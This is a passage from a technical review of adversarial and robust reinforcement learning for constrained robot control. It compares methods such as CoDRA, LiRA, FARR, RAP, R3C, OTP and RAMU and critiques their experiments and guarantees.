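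A larger force makes the inequality easier to satisfy, because w enters Δ with a minus sign. The penalty therefore does not discourage large forces as such, and the designer still has to cap the force. The stability theorem also requires F to be non-negative, but the network for F learns to estimate the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. Advantages average zero, so many are negative, and the theorem does not cover the algorithm as implemented.

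The experiments still show that a force that is harmless for one body can ruin ordinary adversarial training on another. Zhai and colleagues trained agents with force limits from 1.3 to 5.8. On a single and a double inverted pendulum, RARL's results fell rapidly once the limit passed a certain point, while DICARL tolerated stronger adversaries. On the cheetah the limit made little difference, and on the hopper both methods' results fluctuated.

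A further test varied the masses of two body parts across 100 combinations and counted those in which the agent failed less than 2 percent of the time.

| Body | PPO, no adversary | Domain randomization | RARL | DICARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 59.2 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| Double pendulum | 36.3 | 33.3 | 40.6 | 44.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 66.7 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
| Hopper | 14.6 | 22.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 |

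The failure counts record how many episodes ended too early, so they don't show how much reward the agents gave up at normal mass. DICARL's lead on three of the four bodies is more impressive because the domain randomization agents had trained on the test masses themselves.

Zhai and colleagues also flew a DICARL controller on a real quadcopter, which carried loads of up to 98.68 grams through racing gates. Its tracking error was lower than a conventional PID controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32) but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dissipation term, because the PID controller was not a learned controller.

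### The cost-to-disturbance ratio

The method in *Taming the Adversary*, from March 2026, builds the regulation into the adversary's objective. Cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training (CoDRA) divides the expected discounted cost J_1 by the expected discounted sum of squared forces J_2. The agent minimizes this ratio and the adversary maximizes it. In practice both work with its logarithm, ln J_1 − ln J_2, so the adversary follows the gradient

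∇J_1 / J_1 − ∇J_2 / J_2

Making every push 10 percent stronger raises J_2 by 21 percent, so the adversary benefits only if the cost rises by more than 21 percent. In a linear system with a quadratic cost, the cost that a force causes grows with the square of the force, so the adversary has no reason to push harder. It does have a reason when the agent is close to falling, because a slightly stronger push can then multiply the cost. The agent's update keeps its usual direction and changes only in size.

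If the task has some cost even when nothing disturbs it, the ratio as written grows without limit as the force approaches zero, so the adversary that maximizes it would apply almost no force. The practical update adds 1 to each denominator, which makes the incentive to reduce the force fade as the force becomes small.

The "cost" in CoDRA is a control cost that sums the squared pole angles, a tenth of the cart's squared distance from the centre, and a small penalty for effort. For the double pendulum, falling adds a one-off penalty of 10. CoDRA has no separate safety cost, budget or multiplier, so its results are about robust control, not constraint satisfaction.

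The tests replaced the adversary with a constant sideways force. On the double pendulum, where the training adversary could push with a force of up to 5, agents from 20 training runs gave these averages:

- Without any force, CoDRA's cost was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost of ordinary training with DDPG.
- At a force of 4, inside the training range, its cost was 2.63, against 5.13 for RARL. It fell in 8 percent of episodes, while the five main comparison methods fell in 54 to 100 percent.
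- At a force of 6, just outside the range, its cost was 7.29, against 8.01 for RARL. It fell in 78 percent of episodes, and the others in 87 to 100 percent.

Most of the advantage therefore disappeared soon after the force left the training range, and the remaining gap to RARL was only marginally significant. DDPG had 30 times the cost even without any force, so it probably had not learned to balance well in its 100,000 training steps, and part of CoDRA's lead may come from better training in general. Training with a random force instead of the adversary also helped, but less. At a force of 2, the cost was 2.54 with random training forces and 0.62 with CoDRA.

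On the easier single pendulum, robust training with CoDRA worsened undisturbed performance and brought little benefit. CoDRA's undisturbed cost was 1.91, about three times that of DDPG (0.61) or RARL (0.59). At a force of 6, above the training limit of 2.5, CoDRA's cost was also higher than RARL's (34.14 versus 28.48). Costs varied so much between runs that neither difference from RARL was statistically significant.

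### LiRA

*LiRA* (Kobayashi, 2024), short for "light-robust adversary", lets the designer specify how much degradation is acceptable and adjusts the adversary to match. The robot plans its actions with a learned model that predicts the next state and the reward, and the adversary tries to make those predictions fail.

LiRA trains two versions of the model, one that knows the disturbance d and one that does not. The light-robustness constraint limits the difference between them:

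ln p(s′, r | s, a, d) − ln p(s′, r | s, a) ≤ ρ

With Kobayashi's setting of ρ = 1.5, knowing the disturbance may make the observed outcome at most about 4.5 times as likely. The model minimizes and the adversary maximizes

−κ ln p(s′, r | s, a) − (1 − κ) ln p(s′, r | s, a, d) − β KL(adversary ‖ nominal noise)

The weight κ, between 0 and 1, rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is satisfied with a margin. The first term does not depend on d, so at κ = 1 only the last term affects the adversary, pulling it back to mild random noise. At κ = 0 the adversary attacks freely.

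In simulation, a worm-like robot had to crawl forwards while the adversary moved two, three or four joints in its tail. The average κ settled at 0.47, 0.63 and 0.69 respectively, so LiRA weakened the adversary more when the adversary controlled more joints. Kobayashi compared LiRA with training on mild noise alone and with an unrestricted adversary. Agents trained on noise did well under small disturbances and badly under large ones. Agents trained against the unrestricted adversary performed about equally under all disturbances, but poorly even under mild noise. A combined score adds up each method's shortfall from the best return under mild noise, over three levels of disturbance. With three tail joints, it was −768 for noise, −759 for the unrestricted adversary and −553 for LiRA. With four joints, LiRA's lead over the unrestricted adversary, −360 against −394, was well within the error.

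Kobayashi then trained a real four-legged robot without a simulator. The adversary applied virtual sideways forces through the robot's control software, and the robot learned to choose its stride and stiffness. Training used 160 episodes, or 80 minutes of data, which took just under two hours to collect. The whole experiment, including computation and pauses, took more than six hours. In the first 40 minutes, LiRA kept the forces close to mild noise, then raised them.

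The tests used virtual forces of about 30 and 150 newtons, the second nearly equal to the robot's weight. After 40 minutes of training, the robot tried to stay in place against the large force and lost its balance. After 80 minutes, it softened its legs and walked in the direction of the push, and its return rose from 682 to 703. It also kept its balance when a person pulled it in four directions. Against small forces, the fully trained robot stepped back slightly, whereas earlier in training it had stood almost still, which is a small sign of extra caution.

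This is a rare case of adversarial training done entirely on hardware, but it does not isolate the effect of the adversary, because the 80-minute model also had twice as much data. Kobayashi considered an unrestricted adversary too dangerous to run on the robot. An excessive disturbance during debugging had already tipped the robot over and damaged its frame. LiRA's own regulation was not fully reliable either. When training continued to 120 minutes, the forces grew too strong, the robot fell more often, and κ rose too slowly to correct the problem. The tolerance ρ applies to prediction, not to return or a safety cost, so a designer cannot derive it from a cost budget.

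Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, tie the adversary's strength to return instead. In every state, an attack must leave some policy able to earn at least

Q_worst + k (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

where Q_nominal is the best return without an attack, Q_worst is the best return under the strongest one and k is a fraction. If these returns are 10 and 0 and k = 0.3, the attack must leave a return of 3 within reach. On a simulated grid, an ordinary robust agent became so cautious that it avoided the path to its goal, while an agent trained with k = 0.3 reached it. With neural networks, intermediate values of k gave more robustness than a fixed attack strength and preserved undisturbed performance.

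This kind of regulation has a serious drawback for safety because it weakens the attack where the agent is most vulnerable, such as on a narrow bridge it has to cross, even though real wind would not weaken there. If no policy can meet the budget on the bridge under a realistic gust, training against a weaker adversary only hides the problem. Fixing it takes a different route, a better machine or a larger budget.

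### Excluding unsolvable settings

Sometimes the designer does not know which disturbances are realistic but does know that the task will be possible in deployment. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (FARR) uses that knowledge. A setting θ counts as feasible if an agent trained on it alone can earn at least a chosen return R_min. The agent and the adversary then play for

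U′(π, θ) = U(π, θ) if θ is feasible, and C otherwise

U is the agent's return and C is a number larger than any return the agent could earn. Since the adversary wants U′ to be low, it never gains by choosing an impossible setting. The algorithm builds up a collection of agents and settings:

1. Train a new agent against the current mixture of settings.
2. Draw new settings at random, and train a separate agent on each to estimate whether it is feasible.
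3. Test every agent in every setting, and enter C for the infeasible ones.
4. Calculate the best mixture of agents and the worst mixture of settings from these results, and repeat.

In one test, the agent searches for a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −15 for touching lava, even if the goal is there. An ordinary adversary always hides the goal in the lava, so the agent learns to jump in immediately instead of searching the platform. Domain randomization has the same result because most cells are lava. With R_min = −10, FARR excludes goals in the lava, and the agent learns to search the platform.

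On the cheetah, hopper and walker, the adversary chose the distribution of random pushes. These could reach 100 units, strong enough to make progress virtually impossible. Ordinary adversarial training failed on all three. FARR achieved the best worst-case return over the feasible settings, although domain randomization did about as well in some cases. FARR takes a lot of computation because every new setting requires its own agent, and each of these experiments took about 72 hours.

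FARR's threshold applies to reward. A constrained version would also have to check that some policy keeps its cost within the budget in each setting. As the tower example shows, that check isn't enough, because an agent trained on a single setting can fit its policy to that setting's wind. Even if each setting is feasible on its own, there may be no policy that is safe in all of them unless the agent can sense or infer which setting it is in.

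*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) avoids this gap by giving the policy the setting as an input. Its method, feasibility-guided exploration (FGE), looks for the largest set of settings in which the agent can satisfy a constraint at every step, and for a policy that satisfies it in those settings. FGE assumes deterministic dynamics, so one safe run proves that a setting is feasible, but a failed run doesn't prove that it is infeasible, since a better policy might have succeeded.

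FGE therefore trains a classifier on a mixture of known safe settings and recent results. Suppose the known safe settings carry 90 percent of the weight, and a given setting is equally likely to appear in either source. If the agent once stayed safe in that setting but now always fails, the classifier still learns a feasibility of 0.9 for it. An infeasible setting never has a safe run, so its value is zero if the classifier fits the data exactly. Training then concentrates on settings that the agent has not yet solved and on solved ones where it has become worse. On difficult simulated tasks, FGE's policies stayed safe in over 50 percent more of the settings than the best earlier method's policies did. These tasks had no reward besides safety, so the result doesn't show how much task performance an agent would lose by staying safe in more settings.

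The learned set is also useful after training. In one of So and colleagues' examples, a car closes in on another, and the setting consists of its closing speed and the strongest braking the road allows. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the car needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more to avoid a crash. If ice limits it to 2 m/s², no policy can prevent the crash, and FGE rightly leaves that case out of training. The car may still encounter ice once deployed, so an engineer should use the boundary of the set to lower the car's speed before it gets that close.

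## Which disturbances does a learned adversary miss?

An adversary of the right strength can still overlook the disturbance that matters. A robust constraint limits the highest cost that any permitted disturbance can cause, but training measures the cost under a single adversary policy ν̂, the one that gradient descent has reached so far. The two are related by

J_c(π, ν̂) ≤ max_ν J_c(π, ν).

With a cost budget of 10, an agent can have a cost of 8 under the learned adversary and 30 under the worst disturbance. It then passes every check made in training and breaks its constraint the first time it meets that disturbance.

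### Attacks that the search does not find

Suppose a four-legged robot carries goods along a raised walkway. Each step near the edge costs 1, and the budget is 10. A push to the left in mid-stride leads to a cost of 8, and a push to the right just as a foot lands leads to a cost of 30. Slight changes to the mid-stride push lower the cost, so an adversary that has learned this push stays at that local optimum. The agent trains at a cost of 8, which is under the budget, so λ falls and the agent never encounters the push that would exceed the budget.

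Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020, *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*) found such local optima by training several agents, each with its own adversary and random start, and then swapping the adversaries. The agents did well against their own adversaries but far worse against those from other runs, although all the adversaries had the same powers.

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides further evidence. It limited how much an attack could change from one time step to the next. When the limit was loosened, the learned attack on one robust agent became weaker. The looser limit permits every attack that the tighter one does, so an exact search would have found an attack at least as strong as before. These attacks altered the agent's observations, but an adversary that learns to apply forces faces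 the same search problem.

Even a good search targets only the current agent's weaknesses. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that walks east in a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always sends a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary gains by switching to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. If training stops while the adversary is sending a north wind, the measured cost is low. But on a narrow walkway, the first south wind pushes the leaning robot over the northern edge.

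The agent can also forget how to handle earlier disturbances. Suppose retraining lowers its cost under a left push from 30 to 5, and the adversary switches to right pushes. Adapting to those changes the same network weights, so the cost under a left push may climb back to 20. The adversary misses this increase because it no longer pushes left.

Keeping old attacks in the training data keeps an agent from forgetting how to counter them, but it does not protect the agent from new ones. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put a superhuman program for the board game Go through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The program then lost only a few percent of its games against the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the program's computing power, won 81 percent of its games against it.

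### Attacks that the adversary cannot carry out

Designers usually let the adversary push on a few chosen points. The adversaries in RARL and *UACER* (2025) both push the walker's feet. A horizontal push of 50 newtons on a planted foot exerts almost no tipping moment, but the same push on the torso, half a metre up, exerts 25 newton-metres. An agent trained only with forces on its feet may therefore exceed a tilt limit when somebody leans on its back. The choice of points may also explain why a single adversary helped in the RARL experiments but did little in those of Vinitsky and colleagues, who suspect this themselves.

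An adversary without memory cannot produce a wind that blows from one side for a whole episode and from a random side in the next. At each step it typically draws a force from a bell curve centred on a value that depends on the current state. If the curve is narrow, the agent can predict the wind and compensate for it. If the curve is wide, the gusts largely cancel. Suppose each gust moves the robot 2 centimetres and the walkway leaves 50 centimetres on either side. A hundred gusts in random directions typically move the robot about 20 centimetres, so it stays on. In a steady wind, it reaches the edge after 25 gusts unless it corrects its course, which training has given it no reason to learn. An adversary could create this wind by choosing a side at random at the start of each episode and storing the choice.

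A learned adversary cannot produce disturbances that its model leaves out. An adversary that can only push a robot, for example, cannot delay its motor commands. At 2 metres per second, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 20 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance, so a robot that learned to stop 15 centimetres short of an obstacle will hit it. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fragility of current robust agents partly to designers preparing them for only one type of disturbance.

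### Populations of adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues proposed training the agent against several adversaries. Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), starts each adversary's network from different random weights and draws one adversary for each episode. Each adversary learns only from the episodes for which it is drawn. If the agent adapts too closely to one adversary, another can exploit a different weakness. In the swap test, agents trained with three adversaries did about as well against adversaries they had not trained with as against their own.

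The adversaries added disturbances of up to a quarter of the agent's action range to its actions. The tests then changed the friction of individual body parts, which no adversary had done. The table gives the average return over ten training runs.

| Body | No adversary | Domain randomization | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
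| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Compared with a single adversary, the better population raised the return by 75 percent on the hopper, 13 percent on the cheetah and 2 percent on the ant. Domain randomization did best on two of the three bodies, but its agents had trained on random mass and friction, so the test was closer to their training. On the hopper, results improved up to three adversaries and then tended to decline, perhaps because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from. *DiffFP* (2025) also reports diminishing returns from larger populations.

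None of these tasks had a safety cost. If they had, RAP would share a flaw with domain randomization. RAP draws adversaries uniformly, so both methods average the cost, and the average can meet the budget when the cost under one adversary does not. For example, if five adversaries cause costs of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 30, the average of 9.2 meets a budget of 10, even though the last cost is three times the budget.

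A later method, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), comes closer to a fix by training the agent only on the k adversaries that currently harm it most. If the method were applied to cost, k = 2 would give an average cost of 17 in this example, and λ would rise. Dong, Hsu and colleagues tested their method by freezing each trained agent and training new adversaries against it from ten random starts. The table shows the normalized return under these attacks.

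| Body | No adversary | RARL | RAP | Worst k adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

The worst-k agents came first on every body, but their lead on any one body is uncertain because the standard deviations were 0.14 to 0.23. On the cheetah and the walker, RARL did barely better than training with no adversary. Dong and colleagues also argue that a modest number of adversaries is enough to approximate the worst one. Their first theorem doesn't support this, because it gives a minimum group size, not a maximum. Their second theorem, on randomly drawn adversaries, is more useful. If one draw in a hundred comes close enough to the worst attack, it takes about 300 draws to have a 95 percent chance of including such an attack.

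Game-solving methods choose the mixture of opponents more carefully. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Liang and colleagues adapted for robust training, builds up a table of agents and adversaries and calculates the equilibrium mixture of each, much as FARR does with agents and settings. PSRO trains each new adversary against the current mixture of agents, whereas FARR draws new settings at random.

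An old attack stays in the table and regains weight whenever the agents become vulnerable to it again, which addresses cycling and forgetting. Liang and colleagues trained their version, GRAD, with disturbances that could change by only about a fifth of their maximum per step, so a full reversal took ten steps. They tested the finished agents against new adversaries trained from scratch. On a simulated humanoid whose actions the adversary corrupted, GRAD's return exceeded the baselines' by 17 percent under ordinary attacks and by 40 percent under the slowly changing ones.

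The convergence proof for policy-space response oracles (PSRO) covers only episodes of limited length with a fixed number of discrete actions, and PSRO can take exponentially many rounds in the worst case. The proof also assumes that each new adversary is a best response, but the payoff table leaves out any attack that no training run finds. For a constrained agent, the table would have to record cost as well as return.

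### Attacks on trained quadruped controllers

Adversaries can also expose weaknesses in controllers that engineers already trust. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two neural controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One was a simple controller that walks without seeing the terrain. The other, which rarely failed in the field, came from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in tunnels and caves.

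The adversary lost a point for every step the robot survived and gained small bonuses for tilting or shaking its body and for pushing joint torques past their limits. An adversary that instead minimized the controller's reward never made the robot fall. A robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties for things like poor speed tracking and high torque, while a fall ends the episode. This is direct evidence that minimizing reward can lead an adversary to miss falls, the violation that matters most.

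The learned adversary, which pushed the body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, made the robot fall every time it walked on flat ground with the simple controller. Four standard push tests, with constant, changing, maximum-strength and sudden forces from the same range, caused no falls in 1,000 trials. A similar controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons could withstand stronger attacks but still fell. Random pushes seldom form a sequence that topples a robot, in training or in testing.

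For the competition controller, the adversary had three channels, with limits that Shi and colleagues based on field experience:

| Channel | What the adversary changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Command | the velocity the operator asks for | 0.5 m/s in each direction, 0.5 rad/s for turns |
| Force | pushes on the feet | 15 newtons in each direction |
| Observation | the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3 degrees about each axis |

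Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, and a penalty on the adversary's network weights further smoothed the attacks. None of the three channels made the robot fall on its own, but every combination of two or three did.

Only the combination of command and force attacks gives the robot no false information. The robot receives the operator's command correctly and has to follow it. In simulation, awkward commands and foot forces no greater than the weight of a large bottle of water were enough to make a robot fall, even with a controller that had been used to cross caves. An agent made robust to each disturbance separately may therefore still be unsafe when they coincide.

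The failed single-channel attacks are weaker evidence. The controller has a memory, but the adversary's only memory was a few past joint readings in its network's input, so a better search might have succeeded.

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the learned forces on hardware, so they made the real robot fall with observation attacks that combined false orientation readings with bad commands. The robot fell with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2, as it had in simulation. This agreement supports the simulator's accuracy, but the experiment did not test physical disturbances.

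Retraining helped, at least against the attacks that followed. In a demonstration with the simple controller, the initial training did not include sideways pushes, and an adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes, but a new adversary toppled it with rightward ones. A second round of retraining improved its resistance to pushes in both directions.

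For the competition controller, Shi and colleagues replaced the usual random disturbances with attacks on all three channels in 5 percent of cases. New adversaries then failed to make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Average speed-tracking error changed by no more than 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains, so the controller became more robust with almost no loss of performance. But the reported increase in attack strength concerns orientation errors, and the results don't show how much harder a push the robot could withstand.

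Each run of the adversary tends to converge on one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's objective to obtain separate attacks that caused falls, collisions between the body and a leg, and excessive knee torque. A robot with several constraints therefore needs an adversary for each. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies learned attacks and retraining to humanoid robots. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) again finds that changes in command can cause failures. Without adversarial training, its biped succeeded in only 12 percent of trials under the strongest random changes.

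### Testing with a fresh adversary

The adversary from training makes a poor examiner. The agent has had the whole of training to adapt to it, and if the adversary was weak, both the training and the test were easy. A comparison that uses one method's own adversaries, as DRAC's did, also tells little about its rivals. A stricter test has six parts:

1. **Freeze the agent and train a new adversary against it.** With the agent fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which uses this test on a poker program, notes that even a small network is then sufficient.
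2. **Give each constraint its own cost adversary.** A separate reward adversary can measure the loss of performance.
3. **Restart the search many times.** If one run in ten finds the worst attack, ten runs find it with a probability of 65 percent, and 29 runs with 95 percent. The adversary's learning settings should vary too.
4. **Give the adversary memory where it can help.** Against an agent that reacts only to the current state, an adversary that sees the full state gains nothing from memory. It does gain if the agent has a memory, or if the disturbance bound covers several steps, as an energy budget does.
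5. **Hold out whole types of disturbance.** If the agent trained against forces, the test should include delays, weak motors and changes in mass, alone and in combination. Gu and colleagues' benchmark can alter actions, body shape and surroundings, and it includes nine tasks with safety constraints.
6. **Report cost as well as return, and report the worst cases.** Since an average over all attackers can hide a violation, the test should also give the average over the worst 5 percent.

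Finding the attackers that do most damage to an agent can take a lot of searching. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, where earlier studies had used 30 to about 200. The attacker settings that did most damage to one type of agent were rarely among the most damaging for another, so a fixed set of attackers can make an agent look robust because nobody tuned the attack to it. Ranking the agents by average return also put an agent with catastrophic failures first. Testing six methods took about 8,300 processor-hours per task. All these attacks were on observations, but the advice to tune the attack to each agent applies to any learned attacker.

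Few studies of constrained agents follow such a protocol. *TCRL* reports safety cost under attacks that build up over time, but these attacks again change only the observations. In the double-pendulum experiments of *Taming the Adversary*, the adversary applied only forces in training, while the tests also changed the masses. CoDRA had the lowest control cost for all but one combination of masses.

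One successful attack in such a test proves that the agent can violate its constraint, but even a thousand failed attacks don't rule out violations that the searches missed.

### When an invariant set closes the gap

A robust invariant set can guarantee that stepwise constraints hold under every disturbance within the bound, however the adversary chooses it. Local optima, forgetting and missing memory in a learned adversary therefore don't affect the guarantee.

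This holds only if the set has been calculated or checked without a learned adversary. A grid calculation works for systems with a few state variables, and the robust action governor works for linear systems. ISAACS checks its plan during operation against every disturbance within the bound. A neural network's safety value, however, is learned from the attacks that its adversary happened to find. If the adversary never found the rightward push, the network may label states as safe from which that push causes a fall. SAC-RIS and DRAC can have this problem on tasks too large for a grid.

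Even an exact set covers only the disturbances in its model. A set calculated for pushes on the torso does not protect against a delayed command unless the disturbance bound includes the delay's effect.

A cost budget needs a different calculation because it lets the agent enter unsafe states, as long as it does so rarely enough. In a small problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, dynamic programming gives the exact worst-case cost of a fixed policy without training an adversary. No such calculation is practical for a walking robot with a budget on average cost, so the evidence that its policy stays within budget has to come from failed attacks.

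## Do constraints hold in simulation under disturbances not used in training?

Most published tests of constrained agents use altered simulators rather than new adversaries. Researchers lengthen a leg or add mass, run the trained agent, and check whether it still satisfies its constraints. These tests rarely find the worst case, but they show whether the agent stays safe under ordinary differences between training and deployment.

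### R3C and the worst of three simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues call their main method robust return robust constraint (R3C). The agent acts only in the ordinary simulator, but at every step the training program also computes where the same action would have led in two altered simulators, for example ones with heavier poles. The reward critic learns from whichever of the three outcomes is worst for reward, and the cost critic from whichever is worst for cost. The two worst outcomes can come from different simulators, as in the definition of an RCMDP. Training updates the multiplier λ using the worst-case cost estimate.

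The agent experiences altered physics only one step at a time, starting each of these steps from a state it reached under normal physics. A posture that a long-legged robot reaches only after several steps of stumbling may therefore never appear in the training data.

The main experiments covered six tasks, with five training runs per task. The limit on average cost per step was 0.115 for three cart-and-pole tasks, 0.1 for two walker tasks and 0.7 for a quadruped task. One physical parameter varied in each task, during both training and testing. None of the test values appeared in training, and 39 of the 55 lay outside the training range. For example, the walker trained with torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 and was tested with lengths from 0.42 to 0.57.

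Nearly all of the gain in safety came from making the constraint robust. That change alone cut the average overshoot to 0.11 with one base algorithm and 0.12 with the other, and making the reward robust too brought both to 0.10. The robust reward mainly raised the average return, from 684 to 734 and from 674 to 752. The safer R3C agents also earned 9 and 26 percent more reward in these tests than constrained agents with no robustness. A variant that averaged the reward over the three simulators, but kept the worst case for the constraint, came close to R3C, with a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, but tended to perform worse when the physics changed a lot.

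R3C nearly halved the average overshoot but did not eliminate it, and the remaining 0.10 is still large when five of the six limits are about 0.1. The paper reports average overshoot, not the share of agents that stayed within the limit. Each task varied the same parameter in training and testing, so the results don't show whether constraints hold when something else changes, such as when a walker's torso is the right length but the floor is slippery.

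### Optimal transport perturbations

R3C needs a simulator whose physics the designer can change. Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, avoid this requirement by altering recorded data instead. The agent collects experience in one ordinary environment. If a recorded step leads from state s to state s′, the method, OTP for short, replaces s′ with

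s̃′ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + δ)

where a small neural network chooses δ separately for each coordinate of the state. If a joint moves from 0.50 to 0.60 radians and δ is 0.02, the altered record has it arriving at 0.602. One step changes very little. But the critics build their estimates from one step to the next, so a small push towards danger at every step can add up to a much higher predicted cost.

One adversary network picks changes that lower the predicted reward, and a second picks changes that raise the predicted cost. In the experiments, the changes averaged about 2 percent and could not exceed 4 percent.

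The justification is a theorem about uncertainty sets that limit how far probability may move from the nominal model, using a distance the designer chooses, such as the Wasserstein distance. If the set is rectangular and mild conditions hold, the worst model is the same as a fixed rule that shifts each sampled next state. An algorithm can therefore search for harmful shifts instead of harmful probability distributions.

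The percentage form cannot disturb a coordinate that does not change during a step, because s′ − s is then zero and no value of δ can alter it. The set therefore excludes a shove that sets a motionless robot moving.

### Risk-averse model uncertainty

The second method uses the same formula but draws δ at random. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) create five altered versions of each recorded step, with changes of up to 20 percent in either direction. Their algorithm, RAMU, estimates the future cost after each version, sorts the five estimates, and averages them with more weight on the worse ones. It does the same for reward.

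With the setting used in the experiments, the highest of the five cost estimates gets a weight of about 0.46, and the others get 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06 in descending order of cost. Suppose the estimates are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1. Their plain average is 6, the weighted average is about 7.9, and a pure worst-case method would use 10. Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to facing an adversary that can change how likely each altered model is, within limits that the weights determine, so the method can sort five numbers instead of training that adversary.

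### A direct comparison

Both papers use the same five tasks and the same base algorithm, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which raises reward when the estimated cost is within budget and lowers cost otherwise. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, episodes last 1,000 steps and the budget is 100, so an agent may be unsafe in up to a tenth of its steps. Depending on the task, a step is unsafe if the cart leaves its permitted range, a joint moves too fast or a joint bends too far.

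The researchers compared OTP and RAMU with an action adversary and with domain randomization. The adversary learned to maximize cost and replaced the agent's action in 10 or 5 percent of steps, using the scheme of Tessler and colleagues. One version of domain randomization varied the same parameter as the tests, over the middle half of the test range. The other varied a different parameter.

| Body | Changed in tests (ordinary value) | Test range | Randomization, same parameter | Randomization, other parameter |
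|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | pole length (1.00) | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.875 to 1.125 | pole mass, 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Walker | torso length (0.30) | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 | friction, 0.40 to 1.00 |
| Quadruped | torso density (1,000) | 500 to 1,500 | 750 to 1,250 | friction, 1.00 to 2.00 |

Each method produced five policies per task, each trained for a million steps. Each policy was then tested for ten episodes in every altered environment, with the action adversary switched off. The next table shows the share of tests in which a policy's average cost was within budget, then average reward and cost relative to the standard agent in the same tests.

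| Training method | Within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, other parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Action adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| OTP | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
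| Action adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

The methods rank differently on safety than on reward. Domain randomization on the tested parameter earned the most reward, but it exceeded the budget in 24 percent of the tests, twice as often as training with the stronger action adversary. Agents trained with that adversary earned about 17 percent less than the randomized ones and were the only robust agents to earn less on average than the standard agent. OTP was about as safe as training with that adversary and earned more reward, although in most tasks it lost some reward in the unaltered environment.

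OTP's benefit depended little on the base algorithm. When Queeney and colleagues replaced CRPO with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard agent stayed within budget in 62 percent of the tests and OTP in 92 percent. The multiplier allowed more violations during training, with OTP's policies within budget in the ordinary environment for 91 percent of training, compared with 98 percent under CRPO.

### Does an adversary beat random variation?

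The comparison gives every method the same number of simulated steps, and the action adversary needs only one update for every ten agent updates, so the computing budgets are similar. Both adversary settings were safer than domain randomization, even when randomization trained agents on the tested parameter. The adversary's lead in safety was 27 to 33 percentage points over agents trained with a different parameter randomized, which is the fairer comparison.

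Comparing OTP with RAMU provides even better evidence because both alter recorded steps with the same formula. Training with random changes that averaged 10 percent and were weighted equally kept the agent within budget in 74 percent of tests. Giving the bad draws more weight raised this to 80 percent. Using a network to choose harmful changes raised it to 87 percent, although these changes were only a fifth as large on average. So the choice of disturbance mattered more than its size, at least on these five tasks.

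The experiments lack a control in which 10 percent of the agent's actions are replaced with random ones, so some of the action adversary's benefit may come from practice at recovering from odd actions, harmful or not. They also lack a standard agent trained with a lower budget, such as 50. The standard agent trained with the full budget of 100, and an agent that uses nearly all of its budget in the ordinary simulator has little room for anything to go wrong. If lowering the budget gave the same safety for the same reward, a designer would have little reason to train an adversary. Each percentage also rests on only 25 policies, five per task.

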